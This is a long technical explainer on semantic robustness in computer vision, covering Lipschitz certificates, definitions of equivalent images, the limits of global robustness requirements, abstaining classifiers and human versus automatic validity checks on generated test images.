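# Semantic robustness: similar outputs for inputs that mean the same but differ greatly in their pixels

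## What semantic robustness requires and why pixel bounds do not deliver it

Semantic robustness requires a computer vision model to give similar outputs for images with the same task-relevant meaning, however much their pixel values differ. Pixel-level robustness, an older and better understood requirement, means that the output stays the same for all images within a small numerical distance of a given image. The two requirements cover very different sets of images, and much of the literature on "robust" image models concerns only pixel-level robustness.

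A photograph of a delivery van can be changed in two ways that preserve its meaning for a model whose task is to name the vehicle. An attacker can alter the pixel values by amounts too small to see, chosen so that the model labels the van a bus. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. The photograph can also be made visibly brighter, as if the photographer had chosen a longer exposure, and people would still recognize the van.

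We can compare the copies numerically by treating each image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Scaling these values to lie between 0 and 1 is common practice, according to *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). An ordinary image file has 255 steps from black to full brightness, so on this scale one step, or grey level, equals 1/255, about 0.0039.

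Most work in the field uses one of two measures of distance. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance in 150,528 dimensions, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each value. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference at any single value. A pixel-level requirement specifies one of these measures and a radius, and all images within that radius form a ball around the original.

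### The Lipschitz certificate

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. The score margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. With only two labels, the classifier can use a single score f(x), whose sign determines the label and whose absolute value serves as the margin.

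A wide margin does not by itself protect a prediction, because the score may change steeply from one image to its neighbours. The Lipschitz constant measures that steepness: it is an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If K is such a limit for the score, then |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most K times the distance between x and x′. From this follows the radius that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, give for the two-label case:

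radius = |f(x)| / K

Suppose the van photograph has a score of 3, where positive means "van", and the Lipschitz constant K is 2. The score must fall by 3 to change the label, and it can fall by at most 2 per unit of L2 distance, so no image closer than 3/2 = 1.5 can have a different label. A proof like this, that the prediction does not change anywhere in a specified set of inputs (here the L2 ball of radius 1.5), is called a certificate. Lipschitz certificates are deterministic. Others hold with a stated probability, such as those from randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input.

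The reasoning is the same with more than two labels, except that an attacker can lower the top score and raise a competing one at the same time. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives the L2 radius as the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. A margin of 2 and a constant of 1 yield a radius of about 1.41. This method is attractive because it needs only one run of the network, to get the margin, and a division. Checking an ordinary network exactly, by contrast, is NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for networks of useful size.

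The hard part is knowing K and keeping it small. Layers act one after another, so the product of their constants bounds the constant of the whole network. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 2²⁰, about a million, and the van's score of 3 would certify a radius of about three millionths. The true constant may be far lower, but a certificate can only use a bound that has been proven. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of at most 1 and train them for wide margins. These layers often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it.

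As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong about an image can be certified to give the same wrong answer throughout the ball. The proofs also mostly assume exact arithmetic, while deployed networks round their numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) accounts for rounding in dense networks by bounding the error separately. Attention, the central operation in transformer networks, has no finite Lipschitz constant, which is a larger restriction for current systems. Substitutes exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

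### What a brighter image costs in pixel distance

Now make the van photograph brighter by adding 0.1 to each of its 150,528 values, about 25 grey levels, and assume that no value passes 1. The L2 distance between the two images is

√(150,528 × 0.1²) = 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 0.1 × 388 = 38.8

A certified L2 radius of 1, a standard choice on large images, covers a uniform shift of b only if 388 × b is at most 1. So b can be at most about 0.0026, or two thirds of a grey level. An ordinary image file cannot store a change that small. A shift of one grey level, which no one can see, has an L2 size of 1.5, so it falls outside the radius.

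This change is smaller in L-infinity distance, where a uniform shift of 0.1 measures just 0.1. But a certificate at that radius has to cover every pattern of changes up to 0.1, including adversarial ones, so it proves much more than robustness to a uniform shift and is harder to get. Both distances can be large even for a small movement. Shifting a full-height vertical black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel flips 224 pixels from black to white, which gives the maximum L-infinity distance of 1 and an L2 distance of √672, or about 26.

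None of this shows that the model fails on the brighter van. For example, two linear classifiers can each compute their score as a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights whose squares add up to 1, so that both have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. In the first, all weights are equal, and adding 0.1 to every pixel value moves the score by the full 38.8. In the second, the weights sum to zero, so no amount of uniform brightening changes the score. If both give the van a score of 1, both receive a certified radius of 1. Both certificates are correct, but they do not distinguish the classifier whose score depends on brightness from the one whose score does not.

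A certified radius of 38.8 would be hard to achieve, and it would also be the wrong goal. Two images with different labels could both have such a certificate only if they were more than 77.6 apart, since otherwise the image halfway between them would need both labels. That distance corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 0.2 per value, and two low-contrast photographs of quite different things can easily be closer. The ball around an image also contains images that no longer mean the same. Replacing a mid-grey patch of 44 by 44 pixels with any other picture changes each value by at most 0.5, which gives an L2 distance of at most about 38.1. If the patch showed grey road and the replacement shows a pedestrian, a pedestrian detector with a certificate that wide would provably still report an empty road. This failure, in which a model keeps its output although the input's true meaning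 has changed, is called excessive invariance.

So the ball defined by a pixel bound has the wrong shape, and enlarging it does not help. The brighter copies of a photograph lie along a long line in the space of images, and a guarantee about brightness has to cover the images on that line.

### How far Lipschitz certification has come

The strongest Lipschitz result on large photographs so far appears to be LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026. Its main test is ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network combines orthogonal matrices, a step that shifts some features to neighbouring positions, and a step that takes absolute values. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs. Each training update moves the matrices within the set of orthogonal matrices, which avoids a compute-heavy correction inside every layer. This made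 it practical to train networks with one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the stated set of changes. At an L2 radius of 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet and classifies 41.0% of the unaltered images correctly. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, a separately trained LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 41.2% and classifies 57.0% of the unaltered images correctly. Training for the larger radius therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points.

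| Certified L2 radius | LipNeXt, correct on unaltered images | LipNeXt, certified accuracy | Largest uniform brightness shift inside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | about 0.09 grey levels |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | about 0.66 grey levels |

The last column assumes images of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues state neither for ImageNet, so both are inferred. Their training recipe comes from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which keeps most settings of LiResNet, an earlier network that works at 224 by 224. The value range is consistent with a radius written as 36/255. The exact image size matters little, because halving the side length would only double the shift inside a ball of radius 1, to 1.3 grey levels.

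Scale has clearly helped, and Hu and colleagues present the gains as a sign that more will follow. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as they made the network four times as wide. This is real progress against small adversarial perturbations, but it changes very little for an engineer worried about sunlight. The brighter van is still 39 times too far away, and even at radius 1 the best network has no correct, certified answer on more than three quarters of the test images.

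### Where the semantic version of the problem came from

The name goes back to *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018), which drops the limit on pixel distance and requires only that a person would see the same object after the change. It defines a changed image x* as a semantic adversarial example if Ω(x*) = Ω(x) while F(x*) ≠ F(x), where F is the classifier and Ω stands for the human visual system.

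Their attack relied on people's tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour. They converted each image to hue, saturation and value (a measure of brightness). Then they shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, left the value unchanged, and tried again until the classifier made a mistake, up to 1,000 times per image. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for showing such images to human judges, lists this as the first colour-based attack without a limit on how much the pixels can change.

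On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the colour-shift attack cut the accuracy of a standard network, VGG16, from 93.6% to 5.7%. Madry and colleagues had trained another network, then the best of its kind, to withstand small adversarial perturbations, but its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Its robustness to small pixel changes gave it almost no protection against larger colour shifts. When Hosseini and Poovendran added colour-shifted images to VGG16's training data, it kept 69.1% accuracy under the same attack, though they expected it to remain vulnerable to other kinds of semantic change.

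These figures describe the worst of up to a thousand random draws; a single random hue shift succeeded on only about 14% of the images. The only evidence that the meaning survived is sample pictures and the researchers' own judgement, with no test on other viewers. Both networks are now outdated. The definition remains more relevant than the figures, but it contains a function Ω that nobody can write down, and a proof or an automatic test needs an explicit criterion.

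In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) approached robustness through formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves that systems meet written specifications. They observed that a general definition of robustness leaves open the set of allowed inputs and the measure of distance, so one can measure distance by semantic similarity instead of pixel difference. They also described searching over scenes instead of images. A renderer, a program that draws a picture from a description of objects and their positions, turns each scene into an input for the model.

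Later that year, in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) measured distance by the transformation parameter, the number that sets how strong a change is. By this measure, the brighter van is at a distance of 0.1, the brightness offset, and one number replaces 150,528 separate pixel changes. On small images, they could certify ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger than the same verification tools could when the changes were converted into pixel distances.

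### The work that follows

Anyone responsible for a vision model must first specify which images count as equivalent and which outputs count as similar. Equivalence depends on the task, since brightness matters for judging the time of day but not for identifying the type of a vehicle. Similarity depends on the model. For a classifier, it normally means the same label. Other models output an embedding, a vector meant to be close to the vectors of inputs with similar meanings, and someone has to decide the distance within which two embeddings count as similar. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, either place both in one embedding space or answer questions about images in words, and two answers may agree in substance even if their wording differs.

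The next step is to make the changed images and check that they have kept their meaning. Brightening follows a formula, but putting the van in snow requires another method, such as a generative image model, which is a network that produces new images or edits existing ones, often from a written instruction. The model may also alter the van when it adds the snow.

Once the test images are known to be valid, one can search them for inconsistent outputs. Even a very fine search that finds none can miss errors between the points it tests. Mohapatra and colleagues note that correct answers at rotations of 30° and 30.00009° do not rule out an error at some angle in between. Ruling out such errors requires a proof that covers the whole range of the transformation. When a model fails a test or cannot be proved robust, the remedy is usually further training that rewards similar outputs for equivalent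 inputs. After deployment, the model receives images that no one has labelled, so monitoring has to rely on whether its decisions agree across inputs that should mean the same.

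## Stating which inputs are equivalent and which outputs are similar

A requirement for semantic robustness concerns pairs of images. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, give it this general form:

d_X(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ d_Z(F(x), F(x′)) ≤ δ

F is the model, d_X is a distance between inputs, d_Z is a distance between outputs, and ε and δ are limits that someone has to choose. The arrow means that if two inputs are within ε of each other, their outputs must be within δ of each other.

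A direct proof that an animal classifier is correct would need a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Comparing the outputs for pairs of images avoids this problem because agreement between two outputs is much easier to define, but it still requires a definition of when two images mean the same thing.

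### Equivalence by a listed transformation

The most explicit definition names a change and its limits. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, use a function f(x, e) that takes an image x and a transformation parameter e, which can consist of several numbers, and returns the changed image. With a range I for the parameter, the images equivalent to x are

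N(x) = { f(x, e) : e in I }

For brightness, f adds e to every pixel value and clips the results to between 0 and 1. If I runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the van photograph is equivalent to its brighter copy, an equally darkened copy and every copy in between. For a shift by i rows and j columns, the pixel at (p, q) takes the value from (p − i, q − j), or 0 (black) if that position is outside the image.

This definition needs only a formula and a range, so it is the easiest one to test and to prove things about. The range matters as much as the formula, because a brightness offset of 1 turns every image white. Over the widest possible range, from −1 to 1, images of a van and a bus would both be equivalent to the same white image.

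The definition leaves out any change that nobody has a formula for, and it simplifies the changes it lists. For example, real sunlight brightens one side of the van and puts the other in shadow, and a camera that moves sideways records new scenery at the edge of the picture rather than a black strip. Listing two transformations separately also leaves out their combination, so a model could pass at every tilt and every brightness and still fail on an image that is both tilted and bright.

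### Closeness in the parameters of a renderer

A renderer can produce the shadow and the new scenery. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, describe a scene by a vector θ, which holds such things as the positions and colours of objects, the camera's pose, the lighting and the weather. The renderer R turns θ into an image. Two images are equivalent if their scene descriptions are close, and the requirement becomes

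θ ≈ θ′ and x = R(θ) and x′ = R(θ′) ⇒ F(x) ≈ F(x′)

In practice, θ ≈ θ′ usually means that ‖θ − θ′‖, the length of the difference between the two vectors, is at most ε. A slight turn of the camera then counts as a small change, even if it alters almost every pixel.

The user needs a renderer and, to start from a real photograph, a way to recover θ from the image. The definition leaves out everything the renderer does not model. It also combines different kinds of quantities into one distance. Jain and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a single function may not capture distance among such different parameters, and that adding an amount to the weather or the background is not a simple operation. The distance depends even on the choice of units, since ten degrees is 0.17 radians, and switching from radians to degrees gives a camera angle 57 times as much weight relative to the colour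 of a car. Setting a separate limit for each parameter avoids this, and the definition then becomes a listed transformation again, with a renderer as its formula.

A generative model can replace the renderer, with its input vector as θ. But the entries of that vector usually don't correspond to named properties, and we can't tell from the size of a change to the vector whether the image still shows a van.

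### Closeness in the embedding of a separate model

Renderers and formulas both start from one image and produce the other. Two photographs of the same van, taken at noon and at dusk, have no such connection. Gupta and colleagues handle this case with a separate model S, which maps every image to an embedding, and define the distance as

d_X(x, x′) = ‖S(x) − S(x′)‖

This works for any two images, including unlabelled ones, so Gupta and colleagues can use it to monitor models in operation.

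The requirement needs a suitable S and a value for ε, which the paper assumes the user will supply. Every mistake S makes becomes part of the requirement. If S is an embedding that summarizes whole scenes, it may place an empty road next to the same road with a distant pedestrian, and a pedestrian detector that correctly tells them apart then violates the requirement. S may also place the van in snow far from the van in sunshine, and then the requirement does not apply to that pair. If S and F learned from similar data, both may miss the same differences, so F passes when it should not.

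### A written requirement with irrelevant features

Safety engineers tend to start from a requirement written as a sentence. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses requirements that combine a precondition on the scene with a postcondition on the output. In its driving example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the model shall not accelerate. The postcondition is easy to check because acceleration is one of the model's outputs and must be at most 0.

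The precondition is written in words from a fixed glossary, and a labelling program or a person decides whether an image satisfies it. The camera image in this example has 900 × 256 × 3 = 691,200 values, and no practical formula on them can express "in the same lane", because lane lines can be solid, dashed or double, fresh or worn, straight or curved.

The example comes from a Virginia law against following too closely. Mozumder and colleagues deliberately made their requirement weaker than the law, so that any violation of it should also break the law. It applies only at a very short distance and does not demand braking. A model can therefore pass and still follow too closely at 15 metres. A car can also violate the requirement without breaking the two-second rule that they cite. Under that rule, 10 metres is too close only above 18 km/h, so a car in a slow queue could accelerate gently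 and still comply.

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, build a definition of equivalence on such sentences. The user writes a precondition φ_x and a postcondition φ_y and also lists features that are irrelevant to the precondition. An operator Δ(x, f) changes image x in one listed feature f. For every image and every listed feature, the model must satisfy

(φ_x(x) ⇒ φ_y(F(x))) ⇒ (φ_x(Δ(x, f)) ⇒ φ_y(F(Δ(x, f))))

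A model that meets the requirement on an image must also meet it on the changed copy. For the driving rule, the list contains the background and the type and colour of the vehicle in front. A model that holds its speed behind a grey car must not accelerate when the car is blue or when a truck takes its place. The postcondition allows it to brake harder.

This definition needs a written requirement, a list of features and an image-editing tool (SEFAR uses a generative model). It misses any feature not on the list. It also assumes that the listed features are independent of the precondition, an assumption that can fail subtly. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 9 metres looks as wide as a 2.5-metre truck at 12.5 metres. If the tool paints a truck into the car's outline, the truck's width in the image implies that it is more than 10 metres away. The precondition then no longer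 holds, so the formula is satisfied whatever the model does, and the image is useless as a test.

### Human judgement

All these definitions are substitutes for what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write human judgement as a labelling oracle O, a function that maps every possible image to its true class or, if the image cannot be labelled, to a "garbage class" written ⊥. Two images are then equivalent for the task if

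O(x) = O(x′) ≠ ⊥

In practice, a panel of people replaces the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues counted a changed image of a handwritten digit as a different digit only if more than 70% of their panel agreed on the new label.

Human judgement comes closest to what semantic robustness is about, but it covers only the images that people have looked at. Like the function Ω in Hosseini and Poovendran's definition, it has no formula, so it cannot be used in a proof.

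A distance that always agrees with the panel could replace it, but building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could classify every new image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and giving the image the label of the nearest example.

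So a definition with a formula will be either too narrow or too wide, and the user can only choose which. A narrow definition leaves out many pairs that mean the same, while a wide one includes pairs that differ in meaning, which a model can satisfy only through excessive invariance. For proofs, a narrow definition is usually better, since a proof about too few images is still true of those images.

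### What counts as a similar output

A classifier's outputs usually count as similar if they are the same label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also define a looser rule for cases where only some mistakes matter. Under this rule, the model may label a changed image of a dog as a cat, but not as a truck.

Exact equality is too strict when the output is a steering angle or an embedding, so the requirement limits the difference, ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ δ. A Lipschitz requirement ties this limit to the size of the input change, so halving the input change halves the limit. A written requirement accepts any output that its postcondition allows. Dreossi and colleagues describe work that counts a model's error only if it makes the whole system violate its specification. Under this criterion, a detector that loses a parked car for one frame would pass if the vehicle using it still stops in time.

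Sometimes the output has to change. If a photograph moves 20 pixels to the right, a detector's bounding box, the rectangle it draws around an object, has to move 20 pixels too. Mathematicians distinguish two properties:

invariance: F(T(x)) = F(x)

equivariance: F(T(x)) = T′(F(x))

T is the change to the input and T′ is the matching change to the output. Bollig defines both for reordered lists. A vote forecast based on the ages of a group should be invariant to the order of the list. If the output instead lists whether each member of a medical team needs a test, reordering the inputs must reorder the outputs in the same way.

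One model often needs both invariance and equivariance. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car detector whose boxes should stay the same when the cars change colour. The same detector must be equivariant to shifts, so its boxes should move with the image. A tester who confuses the two properties will get misleading results. Suppose a box is 80 pixels wide and the image moves 20 pixels sideways. The old box and the correct new one share 60 of the 100 columns they cover together, an overlap of 0.6. A tester who uses 0.5, a common pass mark in object detection, would accept a detector that never moved its box.

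T′ is not always exact either. Rotating an image by 30° tilts an upright box of 80 by 60 pixels, and the smallest upright box around the tilted one measures about 99 by 92, nearly twice the area. The car rarely fills the corners of its box, so the correct new box is smaller by an unknown amount, and the tester needs either a tolerance or a new label. The same issue arises with the text answers of vision-language models. If someone mirrors the photograph, the answer to "On which side of the van is the door?" must switch from left to right.

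Seshia's classification of requirements for machine-learning components lists semantic invariance, for example to geometric transformations, separately from robustness. The separation makes sense because the equation for invariance puts no limit on the size of the change, whereas robustness normally concerns changes up to some limit.

### Small steps add up

An equivalence relation has three properties. Everything is equivalent to itself. If x is equivalent to y, then y is equivalent to x. If x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z. The relation "the oracle gives both images the same label" has all three properties, as long as the images have labels.

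Closeness lacks the last property. Suppose two images count as equivalent if rotating one by at most 30° gives the other. An upright handwritten 6 is then equivalent to its copy at 30°, which is equivalent to the copy at 60°, but the upright 6 is not equivalent to the copy at 60°. After six steps of 30°, the digit has turned by 180° and reads as a 9. Some of the listed transformations lack the second property. If an image moves ten pixels to the right, its ten rightmost columns are lost, and moving it back leaves a black strip in their place.

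A robustness requirement can be local or global. A local requirement applies around chosen images, such as the photographs in a test set, while a global requirement applies to every pair of equivalent images. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that the two also differ in how one finds a violation. The label of a chosen image is known, so one run of the model on a changed copy is enough to expose a violation of a local requirement. A global requirement has no fixed reference, so exposing a violation requires comparing two runs. Computer scientists call a requirement that compares several runs a hyperproperty.

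### Why a global requirement can force a constant model

Suppose a classifier must give the same label to any two images within an L2 distance of 1. Take any photograph a of a van and any photograph b of a bus, and blend them:

x_t = a + t(b − a), with t running from 0 to 1

At t = 0 the blend is the van, at t = 1 it is the bus, and in between it is a mixture whose pixel values all stay between 0 and 1. The two photographs are at most 388 apart, which is the distance from an all-black to an all-white image of 224 by 224 pixels. If we divide the blend into 388 equal steps, each step has a length of at most 1, so the label cannot change at any step, and the van and the bus have the same label. The same argument applies to any two images a and b, so the classifier gives every image the same label. A smaller radius requires more steps but leads to the same conclusion.

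Boetius and Leue point out this consequence for pixel balls, but the argument works for any definition of equivalence. If a chain of images leads from one class to another, and the model must give each image the same label as the one before it, the two classes end up with the same label.

If brightness offsets of up to 0.1 must preserve the label, every image must share the label of the white image, because ten steps turn any image white. Shifts cause the same problem, because repeating them pushes any image out of the frame and leaves only black. So does the embedding distance if S is continuous, meaning that small enough changes to the image cause arbitrarily small changes to the embedding. A blend between two images can then be divided into steps so small that none moves the embedding by more than ε.

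Robustness to rotation is less restrictive. Apart from cropped corners and rounding, rotations link an image only to turned copies of itself, so they cause conflicts only for pairs such as 6 and 9. Mirroring links an image only to its reflection and need not cause any conflicts. A classifier that adds its scores for an image to its scores for the mirror image always gives both the same label, and it can still tell vans from buses. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's claim that no non-trivial classifier can satisfy the global version for a non-trivial perturbation is therefore too strong in general, though it holds for pixel balls, brightness and shifts.

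Considering only images that a camera could record rules out the blends, but some chains remain, since manufacturers build vehicles of many sizes between a delivery van and a bus, and a renderer can stretch one into the other. Written requirements largely avoid the problem because they restrict the output only where the precondition holds. But a model that never accelerates satisfies the driving rule on every image, so such a requirement has to be combined with others that require progress.

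### Ways out and what they give up

The usual answer is a local requirement, which applies only around a list of chosen images. This breaks the chain because the images along the way are not on the list. Listed images that need different outputs must still be far enough apart. If rotations of up to 30° either way are allowed, the copies of an upright 6 and an upright 9 never coincide, but at 90° some do, and no classifier could satisfy the requirements for both digits. A local requirement also doesn't cover images that are not near a listed one. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that robustness around any number of known images does not imply robustness around the next one.

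A global requirement can survive if it tolerates some changes near the boundary between two classes. One way is to limit how far the scores may move instead of forbidding a new label. Over many steps, the small permitted changes can then add up to a different label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the condition on labels but apply it only to images on which the model is confident. They measure confidence by the score margin and require, for every image x and every e in the range,

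margin(x) ≥ δ ⇒ F(f(x, e)) = F(x)

They then look for the smallest δ that makes this true. For example, they might ask how large the margin for a handwritten 2 must be so that blackening a 3-by-3 square at the centre can never change its classification to 3. Images with a smaller margin get no guarantee. Nobody has a formal description of the meaningful images, so the condition also covers meaningless noise, and δ may have to be larger than real photographs would require.

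A model can also decline to answer. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output ⊥ that means "not robust here". This is a different use of the symbol from Tramèr and colleagues' garbage class, since here the model assigns it and the image may be perfectly clear. The global requirement becomes

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥

Any chain from van to bus now has to pass through a zone, at least ε wide, in which the model gives no label. To build this, Leino and colleagues compute a score for ⊥ from the Lipschitz constants of the ordinary scores. If j is the leading label, y_i is the score of label i and K_i is its constant, then

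y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε over all i other than j

Suppose "van" scores 3, "bus" scores 1, and both constants are 1. For ε = 0.5, the ⊥ score is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the answer is "van". For ε = 1.5, the ⊥ score is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4, which exceeds 3, so the model abstains. Certifying a radius of ε/2 around each image is enough for the global requirement, because the midpoint of two images ε apart lies in both certified balls. Similarly, certifying rotations of up to 15° in either direction covers pairs 30° apart.

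Other versions of this idea do not need Lipschitz constants. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on tree-based classifiers, describes how to convert any classifier into one that gives the same answers inside a region where the original is known to be stable and returns ⊥ everywhere else. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies a rule that gives an input the label of the nearest training example in a network's feature space, or outputs "don't know" if that example is farther away than a set limit.

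All of them can leave inputs unlabelled. A model that always abstains (outputs ⊥) satisfies the requirement, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge, so a robustness figure means little without the share of inputs that were labelled correctly. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) shows that, in two-class problems, a classifier that can abstain gains robustness only by losing performance on unaltered inputs, whatever rule decides when it abstains. A vehicle also needs a rule for what to do when its detector abstains.

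Probabilistic requirements accept a small share of failures. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, draw two inputs at random from a distribution and require

Pr( ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − p

where k is the permitted steepness, r is the distance up to which a pair counts as close, and p is the share of close pairs that may fail. Pairs on either side of a class boundary can fall into that share, so the requirement no longer forces a constant output.

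The probability is defined only relative to a distribution of inputs, which Mangal and colleagues obtain from a generative model. The guarantee no longer applies if the real images differ from the generated ones or change after deployment. It also does not protect against an attacker, who does not choose images at random. The closeness condition also suits photographs poorly, because two independently drawn photographs are rarely near each other in pixel distance. Drawing one photograph and one random transformation parameter fits semantic transformations better.

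The weakest requirement covers only what has actually happened. For a sequence of inputs x₁ to x_n that a deployed model has received, Gupta and colleagues require

d_X(x_i, x_j) ≤ ε ⇒ d_Z(F(x_i), F(x_j)) ≤ δ, for all i and j from 1 to n

This describes a record of decisions, and the model may have faults that the record does not reveal. Gupta and colleagues prove that a globally robust model always produces a consistent record, but that a consistent record does not show that the model is globally robust. The requirement therefore does not predict violations, which can be detected only after the model has made both decisions. A model that makes the same mistake every time also produces a consistent record.

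According to Gupta and colleagues, one advantage is that class boundaries cause no problems as long as no inputs occur near them. Video is a difficult case because a camera approaching an object records a chain of frames in which each frame is nearly identical to the next, and a correct model has to switch from "no sign" to "stop sign" at one of them.

### Choosing a definition

A complete requirement states which inputs are equivalent, how similar their outputs must be, and which images it applies to. For the van, it might read: "For each of 5,000 test photographs, the label stays the same at every combination of a brightness offset from −0.1 to 0.1 and a tilt of up to 10°." This requirement covers images that are both tilted and brightened, but it does not cover snow.

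| Situation | Equivalence | Output rule | Where it applies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change has a formula, and a proof is the goal | Listed transformation with a range | Same label, or a box that moves with the object | Around each test image | Changes without a formula; images not on the list |
| The change is physical, such as a new viewpoint, and a simulator exists | Renderer parameters, each with its own limit | Same label, or an output recomputed from the scene | Around chosen scenes | Whatever the renderer leaves out |
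| The rule comes from a law or a safety document | Written requirement with a list of irrelevant features | Any output that the postcondition allows | Images that satisfy the precondition | Unlisted features; edits that break the precondition |
| The model is in operation and its inputs have no labels | Distance between embeddings from a separate model | Same label or a bounded difference | Inputs received so far | Future inputs; consistent mistakes; errors of the embedding |
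| Nobody is sure whether a change preserves the meaning | Human judgement by a panel | The label that the panel gives | Images that the panel has seen | Everything else |
| A wrong answer costs more than no answer | Listed transformation or a pixel distance | Same label or "not robust here" | All inputs | What to do when the model declines |
| Occasional failures are acceptable, and nobody is attacking the model | Listed transformation with random parameters | Same label in a stated share of cases | Random draws from a stated distribution | Rare failures; a change in the distribution |

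## Checking that a changed input has kept its meaning

A test of semantic robustness records an error when a model's output changes between an image and its altered copy. If the alteration turned a van into a bus, the new output may be correct, and the mistake is in the test. The mistake is harder to notice if the model still outputs "van", because the test then records a pass. Proofs of robustness need the same check. A certificate proves that the model gives every image in a set the same label, so if some of the images show something else, it proves that the model labels those wrongly.

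An alteration can fail by making an image unrecognizable or by changing its label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the model's list of classes. A house number smeared into a grey patch is therefore invalid. But a valid image can still have lost its original label, as when a 5 has become a clear 1. An image can also keep its label without looking realistic, since an obviously manipulated photograph of a dog may still plainly show a dog.

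### Human labellers

Riccio and Tonella ran five programs that generate test images and kept the images on which a classifier failed. They used MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The expected label was always "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Each program supplied 100 images for each digit collection, and the four programs that could handle ImageNet supplied 20 each for it. Each image then went to two of 220 crowd workers, who labelled it or marked it as not belonging to the task.

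When both workers agreed on whether an image was valid, they accepted an average of 96% of the MNIST images and 81% of the SVHN images. But many of the accepted images had changed class, and only 38% of the valid SVHN images still showed a 5. Sinvad, a program that alters the input vector of a generative model, did especially badly. People could read 90% of its house numbers, but only 9% of the readable ones still showed a 5. The expected label was wrong for the other 91%, so the errors reported on them were not evidence against the classifier.

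The programs selected these images by searching for failures. Changing what an image shows can easily change a model's output, so such a search tends to collect images whose meaning has changed. Edits that change the meaning can therefore make up a much larger share of a test's failures than of all its edits.

On SVHN, the two workers disagreed about validity on roughly a quarter to a third of the images. Riccio and Tonella discarded those images, which probably removed the most ambiguous ones. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, used five judges and a majority vote. They also asked the judges about the unaltered image first, which mattered because a generative model had produced it. In each experiment, the majority rejected about 53 of about 192 unaltered images, or 28%, because they did not show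 the intended class. If the judges had seen only the altered copies, the researchers would have wrongly attributed these failures to the alterations.

### Trained validity classifiers

Human labels cost money, so testers have tried to automate the check. A common type of validator uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then rebuilds the image from it. After training on ordinary images, the autoencoder rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator rejects any image whose rebuilding error exceeds a threshold. Riccio and Tonella compared the verdicts of two such validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, with their human labels. DAIV sets its threshold using a second, unrelated image collection, while SelfOracle needs only the training images and a chosen false-alarm rate.

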